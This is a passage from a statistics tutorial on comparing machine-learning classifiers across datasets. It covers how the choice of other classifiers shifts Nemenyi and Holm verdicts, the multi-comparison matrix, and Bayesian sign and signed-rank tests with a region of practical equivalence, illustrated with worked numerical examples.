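The CD also grows with the pool. The table follows plain C4.5 and C4.5+m as the other two variants join them:

| Pool | Lead of C4.5+m | CD at 5% | Lead in standard deviations | Significant? |
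|---|---|---|---|---|
| These two only | 0.571 | 0.52 | 2.14 | yes |
| With C4.5+cf | 0.857 | 0.89 | 2.27 | no |
| With C4.5+cf and C4.5+m+cf | 1.143 | 1.25 | 2.34 | no |

The 14 paired differences are identical in all three rows. The lead doubles, but its standard deviation grows almost as fast. The verdict changes because the multiplier q rises from 1.960 to 2.569 to allow for six pairs instead of one. Every correction for multiple testing has that effect. The change in the lead happens only with average ranks, and it can be much larger than it is here.

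### Three examples

Benavoli and colleagues give three examples of the problem in their paper on "mean-ranks" tests, the family that includes Nemenyi's. The first has five classifiers and 20 datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent, with ranks in brackets.

| Classifier | Datasets 1–10 | Datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5) | 80 (3) | 4.0 |
| B | 80 (1) | 50 (4) | 2.5 |
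| C | 55 (4) | 45 (5) | 4.5 |
| D | 60 (3) | 85 (2) | 2.5 |
| E | 65 (2) | 90 (1) | 1.5 |

A and B have the same mean accuracy, and each beats the other by 30 points on ten datasets. The t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test all return p = 1. So does the mean-ranks test when A and B are the whole pool, since it then reduces to the sign test. When C, D and E are added to the pool, B's mean rank is 1.5 better than A's, which exceeds the threshold of about 1.4, so the difference becomes significant. C, D and E all fall between A and B on the datasets where B wins, so each of those wins counts for four ranks. Each of A's wins counts for only one, because no classifier falls between the two on those datasets.

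The test is right about how A and B place among these five classifiers, since B comes first on half the datasets and A never places above third. But a paper that reports "B is significantly better than A" makes a claim about those two classifiers alone, and their scores don't support it.

In the second example, the mean-ranks test usually misses a real difference between A and B. Their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 1.5. C, D and E have means of 5, 6 and 7, so they nearly always beat both. On 20 datasets, without correction for multiple testing, the sign test has a power of 0.94 to detect the difference between A and B, while the mean-ranks test has a power of 0.046.

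B beats A on about 86% of datasets. The sign test needs 15 wins out of 20, which B usually achieves. The other classifiers rarely rank between A and B, so the lead in average rank is the same for both tests and can hardly exceed 1. But the mean-ranks test uses a variance five times as large as the sign test's, because its formula assumes that all five classifiers are equally good. This raises its threshold to 0.98. The lead at 19 wins is only 0.9, so B has to win on all 20 datasets, which happens about 4% of the time. The assumption is hard to defend at this stage, because researchers compare pairs only after the Friedman test has rejected it.

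Some tests estimate the variance from the observed ranks instead. Eisinga and colleagues describe two of them in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* and find drawbacks in both. The Rosenthal-Ferguson test estimates the variance separately for each pair, so a small gap may be significant when a larger one is not. The Conover test pools the estimates, but its nominal α no longer corresponds to a known error rate. Both tests still use average ranks, so one classifier's lead over another still depends on which other classifiers are in the comparison.

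The third example uses seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of them are naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, which relaxes the assumption that features are independent within each class. When the pool also contains AODE and J48 (a version of C4.5), hidden naive Bayes leads naive Bayes by 0.759 ranks, or 3.06 standard deviations, which is significant because the threshold is 2.64. If J48 graft, a close relative of J48, replaces AODE, the lead falls to 0.611 ranks, or 2.46 standard deviations, and is no longer significant. By the formula above, the number of datasets where the third classifier falls between the two with hidden naive Bayes ahead, minus the number where it falls between them with naive Bayes ahead, is eight higher for AODE than for J48 graft.

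The difference between this pair is significant under the Nemenyi test in seven of the ten possible pools of four classifiers that include the pair, nine of the ten pools of five, and three of the five pools of six. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0002 in every case because it uses only the two classifiers' own scores.

Only four of the 21 pairs in the example change verdict with the pool. The other 17 get the same verdict in every pool of four to six classifiers. *From Variability to Stability* (2024), a benchmark of recommender systems on 30 datasets, found that most ways of aggregating results also gave relatively stable rankings when some methods were removed. The pool mainly affects verdicts on close pairs, which are usually the ones a paper is about.

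### Weak variants of one's own method

A researcher can exploit this mechanism unintentionally, because papers often include several reduced versions of a new method to show what each component contributes. Benavoli and colleagues, crediting an anonymous reviewer, describe a comparison between a new method A₀, variants that score slightly below it, and an existing method B. On datasets where A₀ beats B, the variants rank between them. On datasets where B wins, B ranks first and A₀ second, with the variants behind both.

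With three variants, each win by A₀ therefore counts for four ranks and each win by B for one. On 54 datasets, the CD for five classifiers is 0.83. If A₀ wins on 20 datasets and B on 34, the average rank of A₀ is better by (4 × 20 − 34)/54 = 0.85. This exceeds the CD, so A₀ is significantly better than B under the Nemenyi test, even though B beats it on 63% of the datasets. This is a worst case, because real variants would not rank so consistently.

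Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reversed the ranking of two strong classifiers, TS-CHIEF and DrCIF, without changing either one's scores. Using published results on 108 time-series datasets, they simulated weakened versions of each classifier by mixing its accuracies with those of a weaker method. When they added the weakened versions of TS-CHIEF to the pool, DrCIF ranked behind TS-CHIEF and the difference was not significant. When they added the weakened versions of DrCIF instead, DrCIF ranked ahead and the difference was significant.

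### False claims when only some classifiers are equal

The Nemenyi test's limit on the family-wise error fails when only some of the classifiers are equally good, because the other classifiers can inflate the differences in mean rank between the equally good ones.

Suppose five classifiers are compared on 20 datasets. On each dataset, C, D and E take second, third and fourth place, while a fair coin decides which of A and B comes first and which comes last. Neither A nor B is better, but each win puts the winner four ranks ahead. A split of 14 wins to 6 gives a difference in average rank of 1.6, above the CD of 1.36, and a split at least that uneven occurs 11.5% of the time. The Nemenyi test's false positive rate for this one pair is therefore more than twice the 5% intended for all ten pairs together. The sign test, which needs 15 wins, has a false positive rate of 4.1%. Running the Friedman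 test first gives no protection, because C, D and E really do differ and it always rejects.

Oude Voshaar showed that the error can exceed α even in a less unusual case, where a single classifier differs from the rest only by a shift in its scores and the distribution of scores is very skewed.

### The size of a win

Average ranks also don't reflect the size of a win. In the C4.5 table, a lead of 0.001 in AUC puts C4.5+m one rank above C4.5+cf on breast cancer, and a lead of 0.052 puts plain C4.5 one rank above C4.5+cf on liver disorders.

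The defence is again that the sizes of differences may not be comparable across datasets. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) gives the example of two regression datasets with typical squared errors of around 0.1 and 100, where the first would hardly affect a plain average.

A researcher who believes that score differences are not comparable across datasets has a good reason to use only the order of two classifiers on each dataset, as the sign test does. That belief is a weaker reason to use average ranks, because they also measure the size of a win. A win by four ranks counts four times as much as a win by one, and the number of ranks depends on which other classifiers are in the pool. The researcher has little reason to believe that these rank differences are comparable across datasets either.

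Weighting ranks by the size of score differences doesn't necessarily stop other classifiers from affecting how a pair compares. The MARS method of Rajabinasab and colleagues multiplies each classifier's rank by the gap between the best and worst scores, divided by the gap between that classifier's score and the worst. Suppose A scores 0.95, B 0.90 and the worst classifier 0.80. A's weighted rank is 1 and B's is 2 × 0.15/0.10 = 3. If a classifier scoring 0.30 joins the pool, B's weighted rank falls to 2 × 0.65/0.60 = 2.17, so B looks closer to A. Rajabinasab and colleagues advise using pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's procedure to decide which differences are significant.

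Any method based on ranks is likely to have a flaw of this kind. Fey and Clarke (2011), in *Consistency of Choice in Nonparametric Multiple Comparisons*, used a generalization of Arrow's theorem to prove that every distribution-free comparison procedure that uses ranks and has certain reasonable properties can produce inconsistent results. Arrow's theorem states that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of desirable conditions.

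### Pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's procedure

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair with the Wilcoxon test or the sign test, whose p-values don't depend on the other classifiers, and then correcting for the number of pairs.

*Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence* (Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker, 2025) compared this approach with the Nemenyi test on simulated scores, after a Friedman test in its Iman-Davenport form. Both kept the family-wise error below 5% when all the algorithms were equal, but the Wilcoxon tests detected more differences between individual pairs. With five algorithms and 20 test cases, the Nemenyi test never separated all five from each other, however far apart their means were, because the CD is 1.36 and neighbours are only one rank apart even in a perfectly consistent ranking. The CD falls below 1 only with 38 or more cases.

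Their simulated differences were symmetric, as the Wilcoxon test assumes, but they point out that real differences may not be symmetric. They also suggest reporting a range of ranks for each algorithm. If one of five algorithms is significantly worse than one rival and significantly better than two, its range is 2 to 3.

Papers that show these results as bars on a CD diagram still place the classifiers by average rank, so each classifier's position depends on which others are in the comparison. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025), which compares ways of adding new classes to a trained model, draws its diagram this way.

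The bars also depend on which other classifiers are included, because Holm's threshold for a pair is α divided by the number of pairs whose p-values are at least as large, including the pair itself. In the time-series example with five classifiers, the comparison of MultiROCKET with H-InceptionTime has p = 0.0149. Three other pairs have larger p-values, so the threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and the difference is not significant. Without InceptionTime, only one larger p-value remains, so the threshold becomes 0.05/2 = 0.025 and MultiROCKET is significantly better than H-InceptionTime. Adding a near-copy of an existing classifier makes the threshold stricter, but adding one that is clearly different from all the others doesn't change it.

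Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues examined how often the other classifiers in a comparison change the verdicts among DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiROCKET, four leading classifiers. They repeated the tests with each possible set of four added from 19 other classifiers, 3,876 sets in all. The verdicts among the original four fell into four patterns, and the most common pattern appeared with 48% of the sets.

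They conclude that researchers should drop the correction and control the error for each pair. Otherwise, they argue, someone proposing a new method could add enough classifiers to the comparison to claim that it is "not significantly less powerful" than the best existing one. An honest correction would also have to count every version the researchers tried and discarded, which is not feasible. Benavoli and colleagues, however, consider the correction necessary whichever test the researcher uses. Without it, comparing 23 equally good classifiers would produce about 13 false claims among the 253 pairs. A paper can avoid taking sides by printing the unadjusted p-values and stating which pairs remain significant after the correction. Readers can then apply the correction to the pairs that interest them.

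Another drawback of pairwise tests is that their results may not fit any ranking. Suppose 60 datasets form three groups of 20, on which the classifiers rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from best to worst. A beats B on 40 datasets, B beats C on 40 and C beats A on 40. The sign test gives p = 0.013 for each pair, and all three differences remain significant after Holm's correction. All three classifiers have the same average rank, 2.0.

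*GraphNetz* (2026), a software package for comparing neural networks on graphs, still draws Nemenyi diagrams alongside its other tests. In its own example, with four models on ten tasks, the CD of 1.48 exceeds every gap between average ranks, so one bar connects all four models. Its guide to the diagram calls such pairs "statistically interchangeable", but a shared bar doesn't establish that two models are interchangeable.

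### The multi-comparison matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues replace the diagram with a grid that has a row and a column for each classifier. Each cell compares the row's classifier with the column's and contains three things: the mean paired difference, the count of wins, ties and losses, and the p-value of an uncorrected Wilcoxon test. Colour indicates the mean difference, and bold type marks p-values below 0.05. Five cells from their example on 108 datasets read as follows:

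| Row and column | Mean difference in accuracy | Wins / ties / losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 0.0119 | 63 / 10 / 35 | **0.0023** |
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0127 | 60 / 12 / 36 | **0.0149** |
| ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 51 / 8 / 49 | 0.7452 |
| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0041 | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0033 | 51 / 21 / 36 | **0.0489** |

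Each cell's numbers come only from the two classifiers' columns in the score table, so adding or removing other classifiers doesn't change them. The order of the rows and columns is also stable, because the matrix sorts classifiers by their own mean scores. Average ranks, however, can change with the pool, and the effect shows even in this small example. ROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 51 datasets, loses on 49, and has the higher mean accuracy, but in the pool of five, H-InceptionTime has the slightly better average rank, 2.86 against 2.88.

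Sorting by mean score is stable, but it assumes that scores are comparable across datasets, and a few datasets with large differences can decide the order. This matters little for accuracy on the 108 datasets here, where the order of the close pairs isn't very meaningful anyway, but it would be a serious flaw for errors measured on different scales. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of classifiers. In a paper about one or two new methods, the researcher can list only those as rows and the existing methods as columns.

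Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues want readers to treat the uncorrected p-values as descriptions of how strongly two sets of results diverge, not as predictions about new datasets. They point out that researchers often choose methods and settings because they do well on the benchmark, so the scores are not a random sample. Users of the matrix don't always follow this advice. *A Standardized Benchmark for Skeleton-Based Rehabilitation Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2025) compares nine models and calls any difference with p below 0.05 statistically significant. Nine models make 36 pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, about two pairs would fall below 0.05 on average.

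For forecasting errors, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, keep the order stable in another way, with a skill score. The score divides a model's error on each task by that of a fixed baseline and takes the geometric mean of these ratios, so that an error twice the baseline's and an error half the baseline's cancel out. The order of the models doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, as long as the benchmark caps none of the ratios. Shchur and colleagues also report each model's average win rate against the others, a rescaled average rank that, as they acknowledge, ignores the size of the differences and changes as models join the benchmark. For each pair, they resample the 100 tasks 1,000 times to obtain a 95% interval for the win rate and for the reduction in error.

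The p-values in the matrix still cannot show that two classifiers perform equally well. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues suggest that probabilities from a Bayesian signed-rank test could replace them. For ROCKET and InceptionTime, where the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.1549, the Bayesian test gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better and a 17.3% probability that the two are practically the same.

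## From paired differences to a Monte Carlo posterior

The probabilities for ROCKET and InceptionTime are calculated only from the paired differences between those two classifiers, so the other classifiers in the pool cannot affect them. *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process* (Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues, 2014) proposed the method as a Bayesian counterpart of the Wilcoxon test. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli and colleagues) added the region of practical equivalence (rope), the interval from −r to r of differences too small to matter. The examples below use that paper's default for classifiers, r = 0.01, which is one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of AUC.

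Each paired difference is the second classifier's score minus the first's. On any dataset, it falls left of the rope (the first classifier is better by more than r), inside the rope, or right of it (the second is better by more than r).

### Random weights for the datasets

C4.5+m beats plain C4.5 by more than 0.01 on six of the 14 datasets, so the simplest estimate of the probability that it will do so on a new dataset is 6/14, or 43%. Another 14 datasets would probably have given a different estimate, so a Bayesian analysis also needs a posterior for this probability.

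The Bayesian sign test obtains this posterior by giving the datasets random weights. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of positive numbers that sum to 1, with one parameter for each number. If all the parameters are 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely. A program can draw such a set by generating an independent exponential random number for each dataset and dividing each one by their total. The weights vary a lot from draw to draw. With 14 datasets, each weight has a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.066.

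The prior adds one invented difference, the pseudo-observation z0, whose Dirichlet parameter is s instead of the 1 used for each real dataset. With s = 0.5, z0 gets half as much weight on average as a real dataset. Benavoli and colleagues usually place z0 at zero, inside the rope, which makes the prior slightly favor equivalence.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the N paired differences and add the pseudo-observation.
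2. Draw a set of N + 1 random weights from the Dirichlet distribution.
3. Add up the weights to the left of the rope, inside it and to the right of it, and note which of the three totals is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many thousands of times.

P(left), P(rope) and P(right) are the fractions of draws in which the left, rope and right totals, respectively, were the largest. Estimating a quantity from repeated random draws is called a Monte Carlo method.

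The table below shows three possible draws for four invented differences, with r = 0.01.

| | Difference | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-observation | 0.000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Dataset 1 | −0.030 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Dataset 2 | +0.004 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Dataset 3 | +0.012 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dataset 4 | +0.040 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Total to the left** | | 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.55** |
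| **Total in the rope** | | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Total to the right** | | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.30 |

Each outcome has the largest total in one of the three draws, so the estimated probability of each is 1/3. The totals vary widely between draws because there are so few datasets, and more draws would not reduce this variation.

The weights come from the Dirichlet process, a prior over probability distributions. With this prior, the test doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. After N observations, the average posterior distribution puts a weight of s/(s + N) on the prior guess and divides the rest equally among the observed differences. For 14 datasets and s = 0.5, the prior's share is 3.4%.

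### The sign test on C4.5 and C4.5+m

For the sign test, we don't have to simulate the individual weights. When Dirichlet weights are summed within groups, the totals also follow a Dirichlet distribution, and each group's parameter is the sum of its members' parameters. The parameters for the three regions are therefore the number of differences in each, plus s in the region that contains the pseudo-observation.

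This example uses Demšar's table, with plain C4.5 as the first classifier and C4.5+m as the second. No difference lies to the left of the rope, because the largest loss from tuning m is 0.008. Eight differences lie in the rope and six to the right. Placing the prior weight s = 0.5 in the rope gives Dirichlet parameters of 0, 8.5 and 6. The left total is always zero, so the rope's total follows a Beta(8.5, 6) distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution for two groups. The rope has the largest total whenever its total exceeds one half, so P(rope) is about 0.75 and P(right) about 0.25.

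When the parameters are whole numbers, a coin-toss calculation gives the same result without special software. The probability that a Beta(a, b) variable exceeds one half equals the probability of getting at most a − 1 heads in a + b − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With no prior weight, the distribution is Beta(8, 6), and the probability of at most 7 heads in 13 tosses is 5,812/8,192 = 0.71. With s = 1, it is Beta(9, 6), and the probability of at most 8 heads in 14 tosses is 0.79.

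On the same 14 differences, the Wilcoxon test rejects the null hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero, because ten wins against two small losses would be unlikely if the two variants were equally good. This is compatible with the Bayesian result because the two tests address different hypotheses. The Bayesian test with a rope counts four of those ten wins as negligible because they are smaller than 0.01.

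The zero on the left is a weakness of the method. No observed difference lies there, so every draw gives zero weight to the possibility that tuning m lowers the AUC by more than 0.01 on a new dataset. But if such losses occurred on 19% of all datasets, a sample of 14 would contain none about 5% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues raised this objection in 2014 to setting s to 0, which gives the Bayesian bootstrap that Donald Rubin had introduced. A small s with the pseudo-observation inside the rope also gives zero weight to any region outside the rope that contains no observed differences.

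### What the three probabilities measure

People often read P(rope) as the probability that the difference lies in the rope. For the tests described here, that is wrong. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, define each of the three numbers as the probability that its outcome is the likeliest of the three on a new dataset. They illustrate the count with three draws from a related model:

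| | Left | Rope | Right | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | rope |
| Draw 2 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.28 | rope |
| Draw 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | left |

If these were all the draws, P(left) would be 1/3, P(rope) 2/3 and P(right) 0. The probability that the next difference lies in the rope would be the average of the rope column, 0.52. Draws 1 and 2 count equally towards P(rope), although the rope's probability is 0.90 in one and 0.67 in the other.

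For the C4.5 pair, the probability that the difference on a new dataset lies in the rope is the mean of Beta(8.5, 6), which is 0.59, while P(rope) is 0.75. With ten times as many datasets in the same proportions, 80 in the rope and 60 to the right, the probability for a new dataset would be 0.57, but P(rope) would rise to about 0.96. C4.5+m would gain more than 0.01 on about 43% of datasets. P(rope) approaches 1 because it is the probability that the rope is the most common outcome, and more data can make that nearly certain even if the rope is only slightly more common than the next outcome.

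The software documentation is inconsistent on this point. The package description of *baycomp*, a Python library based on the tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues, defines the middle number as the probability that differences lie within the rope. The library's introductory guide, *Bayesian comparison of learning algorithms for dummies*, describes a comparison on 50 datasets in which algorithm A is better on 25, B on 10, and the other 15 differences are within the rope. It gives the probabilities as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which are the shares of datasets. The Bayesian sign test, with no prior weight, would report about 0.94 for A, because A's total is the largest in about 94% of draws.

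A paper can avoid the confusion by reporting both quantities, for example "the difference lies in the rope on an estimated 59% of datasets, and the probability that the rope is the most common outcome is 0.75".

### From single differences to averages of pairs

The sign test ignores how far a difference lies outside the rope. The Bayesian signed-rank test accounts for size by replacing the individual differences with the averages of all pairs, including each difference paired with itself.

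The Wilcoxon test implicitly does the same thing. Its rank sum for the positive differences equals the number of pairs whose average is positive, with pairs that average zero counting as half. The 14 differences between C4.5 and C4.5+m form 105 pairs, of which 91 have a positive average, 10 a negative one and 4 an average of zero. Splitting the four zeros evenly gives rank sums of 93 and 12, matching Demšar's. Benavoli and colleagues proved in 2014 that if s is close to 0 and there is no rope, the average posterior weight on positive pairs is the Wilcoxon sum divided by its maximum, here 93/105 = 0.89.

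The test uses the rope to sort the pair averages into three regions. The grid shows the averages for the four invented differences and the pseudo-observation, with averages outside the rope in bold.

| | 0.000 | −0.030 | +0.004 | +0.012 | +0.040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.000** | 0.000 | **−0.015** | 0.002 | 0.006 | **0.020** |
| **−0.030** | **−0.015** | **−0.030** | **−0.013** | −0.009 | 0.005 |
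| **+0.004** | 0.002 | **−0.013** | 0.004 | 0.008 | **0.022** |
| **+0.012** | 0.006 | −0.009 | 0.008 | **0.012** | **0.026** |
| **+0.040** | **0.020** | 0.005 | **0.022** | **0.026** | **0.040** |

The weight of each cell is the product of its row's weight and its column's weight. With the same three draws as before, the totals are:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.11 | 0.24 | **0.47** |
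| Rope | 0.43 | **0.45** | 0.41 |
| Right | **0.46** | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The sign test assigned draw 1 to the rope, but the signed-rank test assigns it to the right. The difference of +0.004 has a weight of 0.45, all of which counted towards the rope in the sign test. In the signed-rank test, its pairing with +0.040 has an average of 0.022, which adds a weight of 0.27 to the right.

The C4.5 pair shows the same shift. Of its 105 pair averages, 61 lie to the right of the rope, 44 inside it and none to the left. With s = 0.5 at zero, the average weight on the right is 0.565, and P(right) is roughly two-thirds under a normal approximation. So with the same data and the same rope, the sign test favours "practically the same" and the signed-rank test favours C4.5+m. Neither probability is high enough for a firm conclusion, but a researcher who ran both tests could favour either result by reporting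 only one.

The choice of test matters even more for naive Bayes and AODE on the tutorial's 54 datasets. AODE is more accurate by over one percentage point on 24 datasets and naive Bayes on three, while the other 27 differences are in the rope. In the sign-test example on notebook.community, P(rope) is 0.71 and the probability for AODE is 0.29. With the signed-rank test in the tutorial, P(rope) is 0.10 and the probability for AODE is 0.90. AODE leads by more than 5 points on six datasets, and these large differences put many of the pair averages outside the rope.

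Averaging can also put a pair in the rope when both of its differences are well outside it. In draw 2 above, −0.030 and +0.040 average 0.005 and add a weight of 0.24 to the rope. Suppose again that A leads B by 0.10 on seven datasets and trails by 0.10 on seven others. In the sign test, no dataset is in the rope. In the signed-rank test, every pair of a win and a loss averages zero, so the rope has the largest total whenever the weight of the wins is between 1/3 and 2/3. Without a pseudo-observation, P(rope) is 0.79. With 50 wins and 50 losses it would exceed 0.99, although the classifiers differ by 0.10 on every dataset. Anyone who gets a high P(rope) from the signed-rank test should therefore count how many of the paired differences are themselves in the rope.

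Unlike the Wilcoxon test, the Bayesian version doesn't assume that the differences have a symmetric distribution, which is an advantage for lopsided data such as the C4.5 differences. Benavoli and colleagues consider a case where one classifier is slightly better on most datasets and much worse on a few, so that the median difference favours it but the average of a pair of differences is equally likely to be positive or negative. In that case, the Bayesian test favours neither classifier. A researcher who only cares about winning on a typical dataset might reasonably use the sign test instead.

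### The triangle plot

Each draw produces three totals that sum to 1, so a single point in a triangle can represent it. In baycomp's plots, the lower left corner stands for the first classifier, the top for the rope and the lower right for the second classifier. A draw that puts all its weight on one outcome lies at that outcome's corner, and a draw of 1/3 each lies in the centre. The closer a point is to a corner, the more weight the draw gives that outcome.

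Lines from the centre of the triangle to the midpoints of its sides divide it into three regions, one around each corner. In each region, the outcome at that corner has the largest total. P(left), P(rope) and P(right) are the fractions of points in the three regions. The tutorial's text describes a region as the place where one outcome is more probable than the other two together, but its formula requires only that the outcome be more probable than each of the others. The baycomp code follows the formula, so a draw of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 counts in full for the first outcome.

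The plot shows the position and spread of the draws, which the three fractions omit. A tight cloud just inside the rope region and a wide cloud around the top corner can both have a P(rope) of 0.95, but in the tight cloud the rope's total weight may be barely above one half. For naive Bayes and AODE, the points in the tutorial's plot lie mostly between the AODE and rope corners, and the boundary between the two regions cuts through the cloud. For C4.5 and C4.5+m, no draw gives any weight to plain C4.5, so all the points lie on the side between the rope and C4.5+m corners.

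If the rope's total never exceeds 0.1 in any draw, baycomp draws a histogram instead.

### The 0.95 rule

Benavoli and colleagues turn the probabilities into decisions by assigning a loss to each outcome. Wrongly declaring one classifier better, or wrongly declaring the two equivalent, has a loss of 20. A correct declaration has a loss of 0, and making no declaration always has a loss of 1.

If an outcome has probability P, declaring it has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − P). This is less than 1, the loss for declaring nothing, only when P is above 0.95, so the researcher should declare an outcome only in that case. For the C4.5 pair under the sign test, declaring the two variants equivalent would have an expected loss of 20 × 0.25 = 5.

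The threshold follows from the ratio of the losses, so a researcher can change it by choosing a different ratio. If the loss from a wrong declaration is ten times the loss from making no declaration, the threshold is 0.90, and if it is five times, the threshold is 0.80. The loss can also differ between kinds of mistake. For example, someone choosing between two programs for a small internal project may lose little by wrongly treating them as equivalent.

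The tutorial derives the rule for a single dataset, where the three probabilities are areas under a posterior for the difference between the classifiers. Applied to many datasets, the rule concerns which outcome is most common. When P(rope) exceeds 0.95, claiming that a difference within the rope is the most common outcome minimizes the expected loss. This is weaker than claiming that the classifiers perform the same.

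In 2014, Benavoli and colleagues tested loss-based decisions in simulations of 30 datasets, without a rope. They compared the Bayesian test with s = 0 against a one-sided Wilcoxon test at the 5% level. When a false claim that the new classifier was better carried four times the loss of a missed improvement, the average loss was 0.044 for the Bayesian test and 0.050 for the Wilcoxon test. When it carried 19 times the loss, which implies a threshold of 0.95, both tests had an average loss of 0.061. The Bayesian test did better at the lower ratio largely because its threshold adjusted to the losses while the Wilcoxon test stayed at 5%. A researcher could also adjust the Wilcoxon test's α to the losses, though few do.

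The tie at a ratio of 19 also shows how strict the 0.95 rule is. Without a rope, the rule behaves much like a one-sided test at the 5% level, or a two-sided test at the 10% level, so it is less strict than the usual two-sided threshold of p < 0.05.

Benavoli and colleagues do not correct for the number of pairs. They argue that the usual corrections guard against falsely rejecting the hypothesis that two classifiers are exactly equal, which nobody believes, and that the rope already reduces false alarms. Even so, if a researcher makes 100 declarations, each with a probability of 0.95, five will be wrong on average, provided the probabilities are accurate.

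### How much the pseudo-observation matters

To check how much the prior affects the results, Benavoli and colleagues moved the pseudo-observation from zero to plus and minus infinity, where it counts fully for one classifier or the other. They did this for all ten pairs of five classifiers on the 54 datasets, using the signed-rank test with s = 0.5. The table shows the probability of the leading outcome for five of the pairs.

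| Pair | Leading outcome | z0 favours the first | z0 in the rope | z0 favours the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes, J48 | J48 better | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| naive Bayes, AODE | AODE better | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.904 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | within the rope | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 | hidden naive Bayes better | 0.971 | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| hidden naive Bayes, J48 graft | hidden naive Bayes better | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.944 |

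They conclude that the position has only a minor effect, and no probability moves by more than 0.034. But under the 0.95 rule, a move of 0.011 changes the decision on hidden naive Bayes and J48 graft.

The prior matters more with fewer datasets. In the sign test on C4.5 and C4.5+m, placing a pseudo-observation with s = 0.5 on the right instead of in the rope lowers P(rope) from 0.75 to 0.66. With s = 1, P(rope) drops from 0.79 to 0.60.

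To guard against this sensitivity, the 2014 paper's test computes the probability with the pseudo-observation at each extreme and makes a decision only if both results lie on the same side of the threshold. In one simulated example with 20 datasets, the two probabilities were 0.76 and 0.87, so the test would make no decision at any threshold between them. The width of this interval depends on s. Benavoli and colleagues suggest choosing s so that a single observation halves the initial uncertainty, which gives s = (√17 − 3)/2, or about 0.56.

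They then checked whether the cases without a decision were doubtful. 1,000 times, they drew 15 datasets at random from 70 and compared naive Bayes with a variant that allows some dependence between features. The cautious test gave no decision in 14% of the draws. In those draws, the Wilcoxon test had a replicability, the probability that two experiments lead to the same conclusion, of 0.50, which is no better than chance. In the remaining draws, its replicability was 0.88.

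Any test gives unstable results when the evidence is near its threshold, and the median p-value in the undecided cases was close to 0.05. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that some undecided cases had p-values quite far from 0.05. Running the test with the prior at both extremes takes seconds and shows whether a conclusion depends on the prior.

### Monte Carlo error and the software

Because the probabilities come from random draws, they change slightly each time the test runs. A probability P estimated from M draws has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/M), which is at most 0.0022 with baycomp's default of 50,000 draws. In baycomp's documentation, for example, *Classes with tests* gives P(left) for naive Bayes against J48 as 0.23014, while the overview gives 0.23124 for the same call.

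The R function *bSignedRankTest* makes only 1,000 draws by default, which raises the standard error to as much as 0.016. If the true probability is 0.955, as for hidden naive Bayes and J48 graft, about one run in five would give a result below 0.95. The tutorial uses 150,000 draws, which take less than a second, so there is little reason to use only 1,000. More draws reduce the Monte Carlo error but not the uncertainty from having just 14 datasets.

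baycomp follows the procedure described above. For each of the three outcomes, it returns the fraction of draws in which that outcome has the largest total. Its function for comparing two classifiers on several datasets runs the signed-rank test if it receives one average score per dataset. The sign test is available as a separate class.

The two tests have different default priors. The sign test uses s = 1 and places the pseudo-observation in the rope, but the user can move it to either side. The signed-rank test uses s = 0.5 and fixes the pseudo-observation at zero, so the user can change only its strength. In the older module that accompanies the tutorial, the signed-rank test has a default strength of 0.6 and lets the user place the pseudo-observation to the left of the rope, in it or to the right, according to notebook.community's *Module signrank*. Because the defaults differ, a paper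 should report the test, s, the position of the pseudo-observation and r.

The rope must be in the same units as the scores. The documentation uses rope=1 for accuracies in percent. If the accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1, this rope covers every possible difference, and the test returns a P(rope) of 1 for every pair. The rope's width defaults to zero, in which case the function returns only P(left) and P(right).

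The direction of the difference is another source of mistakes. baycomp subtracts the first classifier's scores from the second's, so P(left) is the probability that the first classifier is better. The tutorial lists the differences as naive Bayes minus AODE, so a negative difference favours AODE, but its results tables put the probability for AODE under "right". The text of the notebooks gives 0.29 in the sign test and 0.88 in the signed-rank test as the probabilities that AODE performs worse than naive Bayes, but these are the probabilities that AODE is better. Running the test first on two columns with an obvious winner is an easy way to check the direction.

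## What the rope does and how to set its width

The analyst has to choose r, because it cannot be estimated from the data. With more datasets, the analyst can estimate the distribution of differences between two classifiers more precisely, but whether a difference of 0.01 matters depends on what the classifier will be used for.

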